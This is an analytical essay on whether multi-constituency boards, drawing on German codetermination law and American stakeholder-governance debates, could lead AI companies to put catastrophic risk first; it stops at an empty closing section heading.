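# Evidence from codetermination on whether multi-constituency boards can prioritize catastrophic risk

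## How worker seats on boards work, and what putting safety first would require

Codetermination is employees' legal right to take part in running their company. In its best-known form, employees elect some of the directors on the company's board. Germany has the most far-reaching system, and Austria, Denmark, Finland, Norway and Sweden have their own versions. *What Does Codetermination Do?* (Jäger, Noy and Schoefer, 2021) defines codetermination by contrast with shareholder primacy, the doctrine that managers should run a company only to benefit its owners. Under codetermination, managers and workers share control, and the company's purpose is to serve workers as well as shareholders.

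Codetermination has lately drawn interest from people who think about how to govern AI companies. Some of them propose a multi-constituency board, on which groups such as employees, investors and the public would each choose their own directors, so that no single interest could trade away safety. They are concerned about catastrophic risk, meaning a small chance of very large harm, most of which would fall on people outside the company. Codetermination is the nearest arrangement with a long record, since German workers have held board seats for most of the time since the 1940s. What that record can show about safety depends on how much power the seats carry and on what a board would do if it put safety first.

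### What a board does and whom it serves

A company's shareholders elect a board, which appoints and oversees the senior managers and makes the biggest decisions. In the United States a single board does this. Larger German companies have an executive board that manages the company and a supervisory board above it. The supervisory board appoints and dismisses the executives, sets their pay, and must approve certain transactions in advance (Sadowski 2021, *Board-Level Codetermination in Germany*). Membership is part-time, and most supervisory boards meet only about four times a year, the legal minimum, so members depend heavily on what the executives tell them.

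The worker seats are on the supervisory board. Employees also elect works councils, separate bodies that deal with matters such as working hours and dismissals. Sadowski cites a survey in which 97% of employee representatives on supervisory boards also sat on a works council.

In German law, all directors, including those elected by workers, owe a fiduciary duty to the company as a whole, meaning they must act carefully and loyally in its interest. Worker-elected directors must put the company's interest ahead of the workforce's when the two conflict, keep board discussions confidential, and take instructions from nobody. Scholars disagree about how well they cope with these duties. Sadowski reports that one sociologist thinks worker directors are in an insoluble double bind, while another researcher found in interviews that most no longer think of themselves as an opposition.

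The "interest of the company" is a loose standard. In the legal commentary Sadowski relies on, it means long-term earning capacity and competitiveness, and directors violate it only through gross negligence or plainly irresponsible business risks. Under the business judgment rule, American courts similarly will not second-guess a board's decision unless they find fraud, illegality or a serious conflict of interest. Directors in both countries are thus largely free to pay for safety precautions, but have little legal obligation to do more than regulators require. German legal writers count the public interest among the interests that deserve protection, but the public has no vote of its own for the board.

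### The three German rules

| Law | Companies covered | Employees' share of the seats | If the two sides split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coal and steel law (1951) | Mining, iron and steel companies, generally with more than 1,000 employees | Half, leaving aside one neutral member | The neutral member decides |
| Codetermination Act (1976) | Other companies with more than 2,000 employees | Half | After a second tie, the chair has a casting vote |
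| One-third law (1952, replaced in 2004) | Companies with more than 500 employees that neither other law covers | One third | Shareholders' directors already have a majority |

These thresholds still applied in May 2026, according to *Grundzüge der Unternehmensmitbestimmung in Deutschland* (2026), a survey by the German parliament's research service. The first two laws both establish parity codetermination, meaning that employees hold half the seats, but they differ in who breaks a tie.

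The older law, the *Act on the Co-determination of Employees in the Supervisory and Management Boards* (1951, English translation by the Federal Ministry of Justice and Consumer Protection), provides for a supervisory board of eleven members. Shareholders and employees each have four representatives and one further member, and both sides must accept the eleventh. Larger companies may have fifteen or twenty-one members. The further members and the eleventh may not work for the company, a union or an employers' association, or have a significant economic interest in the company.

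The other ten directors propose the eleventh member by majority vote, and that majority must include at least three directors from each side. If they cannot agree on a candidate, each side picks two people for a conciliation committee, which has a month to put three names to the shareholders' meeting. The shareholders may refuse all three only for important reasons, which they must state, and the committee can challenge the refusal in court. The shareholders can choose the member themselves only if the court upholds two refusals in a row.

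The *Act on the Co-determination of Employees* (1976; translated text, Gesetze im Internet) drops the neutral member and gives each side six seats in companies with up to 10,000 employees, eight in those with up to 20,000, and ten in larger ones. Two or three of the employee seats go to trade union representatives. The board elects its chair by a two-thirds vote of its full membership. On a board of sixteen that is eleven votes, so the eight shareholder directors, even if united, need three votes from employee directors. But if no candidate reaches two thirds, the shareholder directors elect the chair alone, and the employee directors elect the vice-chair. In practice the chair always comes from the shareholders' side.

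Suppose a company has 12,000 employees and its executives ask the board to approve closing a plant. The board splits eight to eight, so the motion fails. The board may then vote on it again. If that vote also ties, the chair has a casting vote, an extra vote that can carry the motion nine to eight. The vice-chair has no such vote. Appointing executives takes longer. A candidate needs a two-thirds majority in the first round. If no one gets it, a four-person committee drawn equally from both sides has a month to suggest a candidate, who then needs only a simple majority. The chair gets a casting vote only if that round also fails.

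Employees' directors can slow a decision down and force a second vote, but they cannot defeat shareholders' directors who stay united. If one shareholders' director defects on a 16-seat board, the employees' side wins the first vote nine to seven and the chair's casting vote never comes into play. Writers often call this arrangement "quasi-parity". Sadowski summarizes 89 anonymous interviews that Raabe held in 2005 and 2006 with supervisory board members of Germany's leading listed companies. The two sides usually met separately beforehand and then looked for consensus. Chairs used the casting vote mostly during heavy restructuring, and when the employees' side resisted a candidate for the executive board, the candidate usually withdrew. Employees' directors therefore had some influence even though they could be outvoted, but Jäger and colleagues conclude that the measured effects of worker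 seats are mostly zero or small.

To get the 1976 law passed, the governing Social Democrats accepted the chair's casting vote as a concession to their coalition partner, the business-friendly Free Democrats. Göres (2026), in *50 Jahre Mitbestimmungsgesetz*, recalls that the employers' federation warned of lost entrepreneurial freedom, while the trade union federation opposed the law because of the casting vote. Companies and employers' associations then complained to the Federal Constitutional Court that the law violated their property rights, and lost in 1979.

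Under the one-third law, the shareholders' directors always outnumber the others two to one, so no such puzzle arises. The Federal Ministry of Justice and Consumer Protection's *Act on One-Third Participation of Employees in the Supervisory Board* (2004) also covers stock corporations with fewer than 500 employees if they registered before 10 August 1994 and are not family-owned. Economists later used that arbitrary date as a natural experiment.

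Two gaps limit the German evidence. First, many companies escape the rules, some lawfully and some by ignoring them. Sick's *Erosion der Unternehmensmitbestimmung* found that only 60.5% of companies above the 2,000-employee threshold had a parity board in 2022, down from 67.5% in 2019. Second, the 1976 and 2004 laws exempt companies that directly and mainly pursue charitable, scientific, educational or political aims, so the evidence comes almost entirely from ordinary commercial companies, few of which have a public mission to protect.

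### Why coal and steel came first

*Codetermination and power in the workplace*, from the Economic Policy Institute, an American think tank, gives the usual version of the story that worker seats began as a safeguard against public catastrophe. In this account, the leaders of German heavy industry had played a crucial part in bankrolling the Nazis and had supplied the machinery of both world wars. To prevent a repeat, the Allies broke up the industrialists' power, partly by giving workers half the board seats.

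The evidence better supports dating this step to 1947 and limiting it to iron and steel, though EPI dates it to 1948 and includes coal. Zahn's *Labour Law, Military Occupation, and Industrial Democracy* attributes it to the British Military Government in 1947. The historian Wolfgang Jäger, in Route Solidarität's *Wer für sein Menschenrecht und seine Freiheit kämpfen will* (2026), gives the same date and adds that mining still had nothing comparable at the start of the 1950s.

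The premise about the Nazis combines several claims that need separating. Historians do not dispute that heavy industry armed the regime. Many businesses also backed the closing of unions and works councils in the 1930s, according to a column in Asharq Al-Awsat. Their funding of the party is more contested. The American historian Henry Ashby Turner argued in the 1980s that big business gave the party rather little before 1933, and that most of its funds came from its own members. Industrialists made large donations after Hitler became chancellor. "Bankrolling" therefore describes the consolidation of the dictatorship better than its rise.

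The account explains the 1951 law even less well, which a West German parliament passed under different pressures. The Allies were returning the big companies to their former owners, and the economics minister, Ludwig Erhard, had publicly said that parity in steel broke German company law and could not stay. In a ballot of the metalworkers' union, 95.8% of those voting backed a strike. The chancellor, Konrad Adenauer, met the union leader Hans Böckler on 11 January 1951 and agreed that a settlement for coal and steel would set no precedent for the rest of the economy. A week later 92.8% of voting miners also backed action, bringing the total prepared to strike to around 650,000. Employers and unions agreed on guidelines on 25 January, and the law followed in May. Germany could not rebuild without coal and steel, and Jäger attributes the government's concession to that dependence and the unions'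 strength.

According to McGaughey's *The codetermination bargains* (2015), worker seats in Germany began as collective agreements between employers and unions, which legislators later wrote into law, first in 1918–22 and again in 1945–51. Both times, employers were unusually weak and the unions were united in wanting a voice in the company.

The wish to prevent another catastrophe came mainly from the occupiers in 1947, and bargaining strength explains most of what came after. The Allies tried to disperse the owners' power, but they gave no director the specific task of watching for public danger. The 1951 law does hint at a wider duty, since it lets a union federation object to a workforce candidate if the federation has grounds to doubt that the candidate would work responsibly for the good of the company "and the economy as a whole".

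### Why a company faces only part of a catastrophe

A company's activity creates an external cost when it harms people who have no part in the decision and aren't compensated. Sadowski mentions a mild example from codetermined boards, where researchers saw the two sides tend to compromise at the expense of secondary or foreign workers. Catastrophic risk is an extreme example, because nearly all of the harm would fall on people outside the company.

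Lawsuits are supposed to correct this by making companies pay for the damage they do. They can roughly do so for moderate harms, but not for very large ones. The reason is limited liability, the rule that shareholders can lose only what they invested. Victims can claim against the company but not against shareholders' houses or savings, so once the company's assets are gone, the remaining victims go unpaid.

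If a disaster has probability *p* and would cause harm *H*, society's expected loss is *p* × *H*. For a company with assets *A*, the expected loss is only *p* × *A* whenever *H* is larger than *A*. If a company with $10 billion in assets has a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of causing $1 trillion of harm, society's expected loss is $1 billion a year and the shareholders' is $10 million. A precaution that removes the danger for $100 million a year would save society ten times its cost but save the shareholders only a tenth of it.

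Regulation and insurance can narrow the gap, and executives may care about strangers regardless of profit. Employees have more to lose from a bankruptcy than investors do, since they cannot spread their jobs over many companies. But their financial stake is also limited, because a worker loses the same job whether the harm is $20 billion or $1 trillion.

### Balancing and overriding priority

A board could weigh the safety of outsiders against other interests, so that enough gain elsewhere could outweigh it. This approach, called balancing, is one version of stakeholder governance, in which directors may or must consider groups other than shareholders, regardless of who elects the directors.

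American law has a company form built on this idea, the public benefit corporation, whose directors must balance profit, the interests of the people its conduct affects, and a public purpose stated in its charter. Delaware, where most large American companies incorporate, adopted the form in 2013, and both OpenAI and Anthropic use it. The Delaware statute sets no weights for the three considerations. Directors meet their duty if they were informed and disinterested and a person of sound judgment could have approved the decision. Only shareholders can sue over the balance, so other people who bear the risk cannot enforce it. The shareholders who sue must hold at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, $2 million worth if that is less.

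The alternative is an overriding priority, which treats a safety limit as a condition to be met before any other interest counts. The difference is easiest to see in notation. For each plan *x* open to the board, let *V*(*x*) be the gain to investors, *W*(*x*) the gain to employees and *p*(*x*) the probability of disaster, with *H* again the harm. A balancing board with weights *a*, *b* and *c* would

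maximize *a*·*V*(*x*) + *b*·*W*(*x*) − *c*·*p*(*x*)·*H*

while a board with an overriding priority would

maximize *a*·*V*(*x*) + *b*·*W*(*x*), subject to *p*(*x*) ≤ *L*

where *L* is the highest probability of disaster that anyone may accept.

Under the first rule, a large enough investor gain can justify any increase in risk. If a plan raises the probability of disaster by *d*, an extra investor gain of *c*·*d*·*H*/*a* makes up for it. A larger *c* raises the gain required but never rules the plan out. The two rules can pick the same plan for a single decision if *c* is high enough. But as the potential gain grows, the balancing board accepts more risk, while the board with a limit does not.

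A limit cannot sensibly be zero, since almost any activity carries some chance of disaster. It has to cover the company's decisions together, because a hundred separate decisions that each carry a one-in-a-thousand risk add up to a chance of nearly one in ten. Below the limit, the second formula gives no credit for reducing risk further, so a careful board would keep a weight on safety as well. Somebody also has to estimate *p*(*x*), and an optimistic estimate could let through a decision that breaches the limit.

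Neither formula describes a codetermined board very well. Sadowski argues that such a board has no fixed objective to maximize, and that the two sides determine the company's interest by negotiating, if they manage to agree. The weights in the first formula would then be a result of the bargaining. An overriding priority has to be set before the bargaining starts, and someone needs the power to enforce it. German law contains at least one rule of that kind. Under the 1951 law, the executive board must include a labour director, and the supervisory board cannot appoint one against the votes of most of the employees' directors, even if everyone else favours the candidate.

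## The case for seating employees and the public

Americans who campaigned for worker seats on boards were mostly concerned with pay. Workers' share of company profits had shrunk for two generations while shareholders' had grown, and in 2018 two Democratic senators proposed to change who elects directors. Tammy Baldwin's Reward Work Act would have barred a company from national stock exchanges unless its employees elected at least a third of the board, with one vote each. Elizabeth Warren's Accountable Capitalism Act set the share at two fifths and covered any corporation with more than $1 billion in annual gross receipts, listed or not. These corporations would also have needed a federal charter, with duties modelled on those of Delaware's public benefit corporation. Congress has enacted neither bill.

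Neither bill would have given employees a majority or the public a seat. According to EPI, German unions took the 1952 law that gave employees one-third of board seats as a defeat and did not regard it as real power-sharing. Still, the bills and the scholarship around them supply most of the arguments that people now apply to AI companies. These arguments concern wages and working conditions, so each needs some extra assumption to apply to catastrophic risk.

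### Employees know of dangers before directors do

One argument for seating employees is that directors see little of the company themselves. Hayden and Bodie (2019), in *Reconstructing the Corporation*, point out that the managers and paid advisers on whom directors rely often have interests of their own. Employees learn about the company by working there. In a typical merger, a few executives agree on a deal, a small team checks it quickly and in secret, and the board approves it without hearing from shop-floor workers who could have said it would not work. A director elected by the workforce would bring some of that knowledge to the board before the vote.

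An American union cannot easily replace board seats for employees. The Roosevelt Institute (2020), a think tank that favours worker seats, notes that unions may bargain only over the terms and conditions of employment. Hayden and Bodie list new product lines among the subjects that employers may decide without bargaining. A union at an AI company could therefore insist on negotiating the safety team's hours, but not whether to release a model that worried the team.

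Brookings' *Researchers United?*, by a venture capitalist who has invested in AI for over a decade, applies the argument to AI laboratories. It argues that their technical staff know which fixes might help and which would backfire, hear more criticism than executives do, have less pride at stake in changing their minds, and "may spot risks and flaws before leaders do". The article suggests that staff press for an elected representative on the board and for formal bodies, such as works councils, to advise executives.

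Employees' knowledge can help a board prevent a catastrophe only if they can see the danger beforehand. Anyone who walks past a corroded valve can see it, but the danger from an AI model may depend on what outsiders do with it after release, or on behaviour that no test has revealed, so the staff could be as surprised as the directors. Knowledge is also uneven within a company. If a few dozen specialists understand a hazard and several thousand colleagues in sales and support do not, the specialists cast only a few dozen of the votes for employee directors.

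The merger example also differs from catastrophic risk. Shareholders want to know if a merger will fail, because they would lose money on it. But a board might know that a product carries a small chance of disaster and still think the risk worth taking, because the board would bear only a fraction of the harm. Better information would not solve that problem.

### Employees cannot diversify away the loss of a job

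Advocates, including Leo Strine, a former chief justice of Delaware, point to employees' own stake in the company. Workers, write Strine, Kovvali and Williams (2022) in *Lifting Labor's Voice*, "cannot diversify away the risk of its failure, as stockholders do". An investor with equal stakes in a hundred companies loses 1% when one of them fails, and can welcome a gamble at each because the gains will offset the losses. An employee has one job, and often skills and friendships that are worth less elsewhere. Employees' directors should therefore be slower to risk the company's survival.

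Opponents of codetermination accept much of this. Strine and colleagues cite two, the law professors Jens Dammann and Horst Eidenmüller, who suggest that workers' concentrated stake would make them too averse to risk. Someone worried about catastrophes could see that aversion as a reason to seat workers on boards.

Employees' stake in the company gives them a reason to prevent catastrophic harm to strangers only if that harm would also ruin the company, and if employees think that ruin likely enough to affect their vote. Even then, the amount they could lose is limited, as it is for investors. A catastrophe bad enough to threaten employees' own lives would threaten investors and directors too, so it gives no special reason to seat employees.

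AI companies complicate the argument because they pay many of their staff partly in shares. Suppose that launching a model early would raise the share price by half but carries a one-in-a-thousand chance of a disaster that destroys the company. An employee who receives only a salary gains nothing from the launch and takes a small risk of losing her job, so she has reason to vote no. A colleague who holds $2 million in shares would almost certainly gain $1 million, against an expected loss of about $2,000 on the shares and the same small risk to his job. He would have to be extremely cautious to refuse on financial grounds.

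If the chance of ruin were one in five, a diversified investor should still accept the gamble, since the expected value of the shares rises by 20%. The employee might well refuse, because most of his wealth would depend on the result. The undiversified-risk argument is therefore strongest when the company faces a large chance of ruin. At the small odds typical of catastrophic risk, owning shares gives the employee a reason to favor launching.

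Employees' incentives also depend on the form of their equity and how much of it they still hold. An option, the right to buy shares later at a fixed price, gains value when the share price rises and can at worst expire worthless, so its holder has reason to favor large price swings. Staff who have sold most of their shares have less to lose from the company's failure and less to gain from its growth, and can more easily vote for what they think is right.

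Competition can lead even salaried employees to favor speed over caution. The Brookings article describes AI laboratories as in a race for survival and acknowledges that some staff may worry about slowing their company down. If employees think a rival's success is more likely than a disaster to cost them their jobs, relying on a single job gives them a reason to hurry.

How a company counts votes decides which of these employees prevail. Both Senate bills rely on elections by the whole workforce, and the Reward Work Act explicitly gives each employee one vote, which would dilute the influence of the few with fortunes in shares. *Shared Code*, a set of proposals for AI companies from the nonprofit Collective Intelligence Project, also recommends an electorate that runs from elite engineers to support staff. Yet one of the companies it treats as a model is Ginkgo Bioworks, a biotechnology firm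 that created a class of employee stock with ten times the usual votes per share when it went public in 2021. Employees hold these votes in proportion to their shares, so those with the most to gain from a rising price have the most power. *Shared Code* warns that employees cannot necessarily be relied on to act in the public interest, particularly when a small elite stands to earn a great deal.

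### Goodwill gives outsiders no votes

Many executives say they care about more than shareholders, but defenders of elected seats argue that a promise to consider people is worth little if they cannot remove the person who made it. Strine and colleagues explain that most American states allow directors to treat workers or communities as ends in themselves. Delaware allows spending on them if it bears a rational relationship to stockholders' interests, and requires the board to seek the highest price when the company is for sale. In all these states, directors must serve stockholders and may choose whether to consider anyone else. Only stockholders vote, so they can remove a director who gives up profit to benefit others.

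Bodie and Hayden, in *Codetermination*, conclude that asking directors to consider more interests "leaves our current corporate governance machine untouched". They would give employees votes, but they wrote in an earlier work that "those who are outside the firm should not participate in governance".

Hayden and Bodie use two tests to decide who should vote. The first is whether someone takes part in joint production, meaning work that people have to do together inside one organization because they could not arrange it through separate contracts. Investors and employees take part in it, but a supplier who only sells paint to a painting contractor does not. The second is whether there is an accurate and manageable marker of someone's interest. Shares measure an investor's stake and the payroll identifies employees, but a company may hardly know who its customers are. They would rely on contracts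 and regulation to protect customers and neighbours. For example, environmental law can charge a company for its pollution.

A bystander to a catastrophe has no contract with the company, though, and a company cannot pay for damage beyond its assets, so protecting bystanders falls to regulation. If regulators could measure the hazard and limit it in time, a public seat on the board would add little. The case for a public seat at an AI company rests on the belief that they cannot. The Brookings article supports this belief with the claim that staff can act much faster than governments can legislate.

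Employees might stand in for the public, but only if they would vote as outsiders would want. Strine and colleagues cite a European survey in which worker directors ranked the company's profitability and survival just behind employees' concerns and well ahead of everything else. This supports their point that such directors will not wreck the business, but it is less encouraging for people outside the company.

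The number of seats also matters. On a board of fifteen, where a majority is eight, the Reward Work Act would give employees five seats and the Accountable Capitalism Act would give them six. If investors, employees and the public each had five seats, the public's directors would need at least three other votes to block a dangerous plan, and both of the other groups earn money from the company. Five seats would give the public's directors some bargaining power, but they would need a majority or a veto to be sure of blocking the plan.

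### A protected seat lets dissent be heard

Even if employee directors lose a vote, having them on the board may be better than leaving employees with no one to tell. An employee who believes the company is about to do something dangerous can go to a manager. If the manager does nothing, most of the remaining choices have serious drawbacks. Resigning removes the person who saw the problem from the company. Leaking breaks a promise of confidentiality and may end a career. Most American employees work "at will", which means the employer can dismiss them for almost any reason.

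An elected director has a standing right to raise the matter with the people who can stop it. According to Strine and colleagues, German law also bars the company from obstructing worker directors, dismissing them at will or holding back their careers because of what they do on the board. Worker directors keep their ordinary wages and receive training at the company's expense. Their terms generally run for five years, so they can lose several arguments and still have time to raise others. In the United States, most directors now face election every year, and Strine and colleagues want worker directors to serve at least three years to make learning the job worthwhile.

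The protection is limited because worker directors still have a duty of confidentiality, so one who warns of a disaster and loses the vote must choose between resigning and leaking. For catastrophic risk, worker directors need further powers, such as a legal right to take the warning to a regulator or to delay the decision while someone independent reviews it.

The engineer who brings the evidence to the director also needs protection. German works council members have their own safeguards against retaliation, but American companies lack works councils. Strine and colleagues propose a partial substitute, a board committee on the workforce that includes at least one worker director and oversees pay, discrimination and workers' safety. An AI company would have to extend the committee's remit to the safety of people who do not work there.

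A representative with a protected voice must also be inclined to dissent. The Brookings article raises the question of how a board's discussion about firing its chief executive might have gone with a staff representative present. It also notes that AI staff once threatened to quit en masse to get their fired boss back, so the representative might have opposed the directors who wanted him gone.

### Who would sit for the public

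Proposals to seat the public directly go back at least to the 1970s, when pollution, unsafe products and bribery had turned many Americans against large companies. The law professor Christopher Stone wrote that "the people who call the shots don't bear the risks," a line that the 1980 article *Case for Corporate Democracy* took up. In *Where the Law Ends* (1975), Stone proposed that the largest companies have public directors, chosen with the help of a public authority. He also wanted specialized directors where a company kept breaking the law or an industry posed a particular hazard. Normington, in a review, called the plan innovative, controversial and far-reaching. The specialized director is the closest equivalent in this older literature to a board seat for AI safety.

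State appointment has the advantage that voters can hold a government responsible for its appointees. Jones and Goldberg (1982) defended it on those grounds in *Governing the Large Corporation*, though they allowed that such directors "may or may not" make companies behave acceptably. They argued that managers who claim to act responsibly towards society are following a vague doctrine that nobody elected them to interpret, and that directors appointed by a government would fit better with democracy. Their argument is about who has the right to decide, and it would hold even if the decisions were no safer. A government that buys an AI company's products, or wants it to beat foreign rivals, might well appoint a director who wants the company to move quickly.

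Random selection avoids that. The Collective Intelligence Project cites Belgium's permanent citizens' council as proof that such bodies can be effective and popular, and proposes a stakeholder council for AI companies, made up of experts and ordinary people who serve in rotation. The council might hold a board seat or work under contract, like Meta's Oversight Board, and its decisions might or might not bind the company. Separate "evaluation juries" of specialists would score how serious a model's test results are when it is unclear whether they are acceptable. People chosen by lottery have no career in the company to protect, but they have little time to learn a difficult subject and may depend on whoever briefs them.

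Civil society organizations, such as scientific academies, consumer groups or charities, could nominate directors instead. The union seats under the 1976 German law are a rough precedent, since unions may fill them with officials from outside the company. In the Dutch variant that Strine and colleagues describe, works councils recommend candidates who cannot be employees or members of a union connected with the company. These nominees are independent, but they are often remote from the workforce's daily concerns. An AI company would also have to settle which organizations may nominate directors, and if it chose them itself, it could pick friendly ones.

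The Collective Intelligence Project includes a "golden share" in its list of devices, which would give an outside organization the right to stop the company if it committed specified violations of its mission. This right does not rely on winning votes, so it comes closer to an overriding priority than any board seat does.

Any method of choosing public directors requires deciding who counts as the public. By Hayden and Bodie's second test, one vote per person would be an accurate measure, because everyone has much the same interest in surviving, but no electoral roll covers everyone whom a catastrophe could reach. Strine and colleagues face a smaller version of this problem when they ask whether an American company's foreign workers should vote for its directors. They call the question moral but give practical reasons for saying no. A public director appointed by one country would not represent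 most of the people at risk.

People not yet born might bear most of the loss in the very worst catastrophes, but they cannot vote, sit on a jury or join a charity. Someone alive has to speak for them, and they can neither instruct nor remove that person. Their interests may also differ from those of the living. A sick person today might reasonably accept some risk to later generations for a faster cure, and the Collective Intelligence Project notes that AI experts disagree about whether speed or caution serves the public better. A director who faithfully represented the living could vote for a launch that a director for future people would have to oppose.

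## The case that a board with many constituencies answers to none

Most critics of multi-constituency boards accept that companies harm outsiders and that somebody should stop them. They object that a director who has to serve investors, employees and the public can defend almost any decision by pointing to one of those groups, so nobody can hold the director to account. Lawyers have made this complaint since the 1930s. It usually combines the claims that having several goals leaves no standard for judging directors, that managers profit from the resulting freedom, and that promises to look after everyone delay the laws that would protect people. Each claim could be true without the others, and the quality of the evidence for them varies.

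### Several goals and no standard

The debate began with *For Whom Are Corporate Managers Trustees?* (Dodd, 1932), which argued that public opinion was coming to see the large corporation as an institution with a social service to perform as well as profits to make. Critics of stakeholder governance still draw on the reply by Berle (1932). Berle agreed with Dodd in theory, because the men who ran a few hundred great corporations did govern American industry, much as princes govern a country. But they did not think of themselves that way, their bankers and lawyers did not encourage them to, and no mechanism could make them. If the law loosened their duty to stockholders, Berle expected their power to become "for all practical purposes absolute" and expected them to use it to press their own claims on the company's wealth. He therefore thought the law should keep that duty until somebody could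 offer "a clear and reasonably enforceable scheme of responsibilities to someone else".

Berle thought stockholders might one day share a company's income equally with other claimants, and he wrote that most students of corporate finance dreamed of managers with enforceable duties to investors, workers, customers and the community. But he opposed giving managers the power to balance these interests before there was a way to enforce those duties. Board seats that employees fill by election might provide one, so his argument is against unsupervised discretion and largely does not apply to codetermination.

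Frank Easterbrook and Daniel Fischel argued in *The Economic Structure of Corporate Law* (1991), a leading economic account of company law, that a manager told to serve two masters is accountable to neither, because he can answer any demand from one by citing the interests of the other. In a passage that Kovvali (2023) quotes, they described two ways for society to get better conduct from a company: change the prices it faces, or change its structure "so that it is less apt to maximize wealth". A pollution tax changes prices by making dirty production expensive, and it leaves directors with one measurable goal. Telling directors to care about pollution changes the structure, and Easterbrook and Fischel thought it would produce less profit and less clean air.

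They did not think a company had to put profit first, and they had no objection to a newspaper whose founders ranked publishing above profit, as long as investors knew from the start. Rock (2023) traces their remarks on corporate purpose to a 1989 article and uses them to ask how a company can contract out of the default and how the law should treat surprise departures from its initial commitments.

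Their case has a gap on catastrophic risk. They held that maximizing profit helps a firm's other constituencies "automatically" because each party to a transaction comes out better off. But the bystanders to a catastrophe are not party to any transaction, and lawsuits cannot put a full price on the harm to them. A tax on the risk could work in principle, but someone would first have to measure the risk.

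The economist Michael Jensen gave the argument its most abstract form in *Value Maximization, Stakeholder Theory, and the Corporate Objective Function* (2001). Nobody can maximize two things at once unless they rise and fall together. Suppose plan A scores 10 for profit and 5 for safety, and plan B scores 8 and 7. A board told to maximize both cannot tell which plan to choose. If a point of safety is worth 1.5 points of profit, B wins by 18.5 to 17.5. If it is worth half a point, A wins by 12.5 to 11.5. Jensen complained that supporters of stakeholder theory never state these weights, so managers can choose them afterwards to suit the plan they already wanted. He proposed that managers maximize the company's long-run market value and that governments deal with harm to outsiders. A board that published its weights in advance would meet his logical objection.

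No American legislature has come close to specifying how much weight directors should give each group. Bebchuk and Tallarita (2021), in *The Illusory Promise of Stakeholder Governance*, examined the 32 state "constituency statutes" in force at the end of 2019, which let directors consider groups other than shareholders, particularly when someone offers to buy the company. Employees and customers each appear in 31 of them, suppliers in 28, and creditors and local communities in 22. Society in general appears in 13 and the environment in two. Fourteen have a catch-all clause for any other group the directors consider relevant. Society in general, which would bear most of the harm from a catastrophe, is thus among the groups named least often. Some statutes also state expressly that directors need not give any interest priority.

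The economist Colin Mayer replied to Bebchuk and Tallarita that leaders often have to make hard choices without clear answers. They agreed, but said they had never treated this difficulty as a reason to reject stakeholder governance. They argued that it made the results depend on how directors used their discretion, and they had evidence on how directors used it.

### What leaders do with the freedom

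In August 2019 the Business Roundtable, an association of chief executives of large American companies, announced that its members would run their companies "for the benefit of all stakeholders". Its previous statement, from 1997, had put stockholders first, and commentators called the change historic. Bebchuk and Tallarita reasoned that a company about to change its purpose would ask its board, so they contacted 173 of the companies whose chief executives had signed the statement and asked who had approved the decision. Of the 48 that gave a clear answer, one said the board had approved it. At the other 47 the chief executive had approved it and the board had not, though two of the 47 said the chief executive had consulted the board.

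Fewer than three in ten companies answered, so the exact share means little, although a company whose board had voted would have had good reason to mention it. The Roundtable's president, Joshua Bolten, responded that most of the signers thought they already ran their companies this way and saw no need for board approval. Bebchuk and Tallarita reasonably took that as a concession. They also read the governance guidelines of the twenty companies whose chief executives sat on the Roundtable's board. Ten had amended their guidelines since the announcement, but only S&P Global had changed its wording on corporate purpose, and its new paragraph presented attention to other groups as a way to advance shareholders' interests. This is good evidence that the signers expected to change nothing, but it doesn't show how directors would behave under an enforceable duty.

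Pay helps explain the lack of change. At the same twenty companies, stock made up 56% of the average outside director's pay in 2018, and 91% of the average chief executive's pay depended on performance, mostly financial results and the share price. Only three of the companies tied any of the chief executive's bonus to a measured outcome for a group other than shareholders. At Duke Energy, which runs nuclear power stations, employee safety had a weight of 19% and environmental incidents serious enough to report to a regulator had a weight of 0.5%. Directors also have a career incentive to favor shareholders. Bebchuk and Tallarita cite a study of a 1990 Pennsylvania law that shielded companies from takeovers. It found that outside directors who opted their company out of some or all of the protections were three times as likely to gain another board seat within three years as directors who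 kept them all.

Company sales test this discretion more directly, because directors negotiate the terms and a buyer that means to cut jobs will pay more if nothing stops it. *For Whom Corporate Leaders Bargain* (Bebchuk, Kastiel and Tallarita, 2020) covers all 105 private equity acquisitions of sizeable public companies between 2000 and 2019 in which a constituency statute applied to the company being sold. It examines the full terms and negotiating history of each deal, across eighteen states. Shareholders received substantial premiums over the earlier share price, and executives often secured extra payments or jobs with the new owner. In 95% of the deals, the sellers negotiated no limit on the buyer's freedom to fire employees, and in the few with a limit, the employees could not enforce it. A handful of buyers made vague promises to keep a headquarters in place or continue local philanthropy.

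Labor unions had supported these statutes because they feared layoffs, yet the deals did little to protect employees. The study considers other explanations, including uncertainty about what the statutes allowed and the need for shareholders to approve the sale, and judges them unlikely. The sample is still biased because it excludes directors who turned a buyer away to protect the workforce. The statutes also did not oblige anyone to bargain for employees. Only one of the 105 deals fell under a law that required directors to consider them, and its terms resembled the rest.

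These findings are in some tension with the claim that freedom benefits managers. If pay and careers tie directors so closely to the share price, then directors do answer to shareholders, and their talk of other groups has little effect on their decisions. Bebchuk and Tallarita also argue that stakeholder language weakens shareholders' control over time. Managers lobbied for the constituency statutes when they feared hostile takeovers. For four decades, Martin Lipton, a lawyer who advises company boards, has cited the interests of employees and communities when defending directors' right to refuse a takeover and proposing five-year terms for directors. Whether that extra freedom would make a company safer depends on who has it. A chief executive free from investors' control could delay a dangerous product or rush it out to be first.

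### Whether promises delay regulation

Bebchuk and Tallarita's third charge is that stakeholder promises take pressure off legislators. Campaigners who believe that companies will reform themselves focus on persuading executives, donors turn to other causes, and officials facing demands for a carbon tax gain an excuse to wait. Bebchuk and Tallarita note that five large environmental organizations alone had combined annual budgets above $500 million and more than 2,000 employees, so a change in where such groups direct their work could matter a great deal.

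This mechanism is plausible, but its effect has not been measured. Bebchuk and Tallarita do not identify a law that stakeholder promises delayed, and it would be hard to prove that one would otherwise have passed. William Savitt and Aneil Kovvali, in *On the Promise of Stakeholder Governance*, reply that business leaders face too much pressure over share prices and quarterly earnings, which harms their companies and society, and that carrying on as before should not be an option. They acknowledge that a more inclusive model would not solve every problem. Savitt is a partner at Lipton's law firm, so he belongs to the group whose motives Bebchuk and Tallarita question, though he could still be right about quarterly earnings.

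The charge that stakeholder governance displaces regulation is weaker against codetermination than against voluntary promises. Germany built up extensive labor and environmental law in the same decades that it extended worker seats on boards, which at least shows that a country can have both. An AI company with an impressive-looking board is more worrying, because legislators who know little about the technology might accept the board as a substitute for rules.

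### Directors with voters of their own

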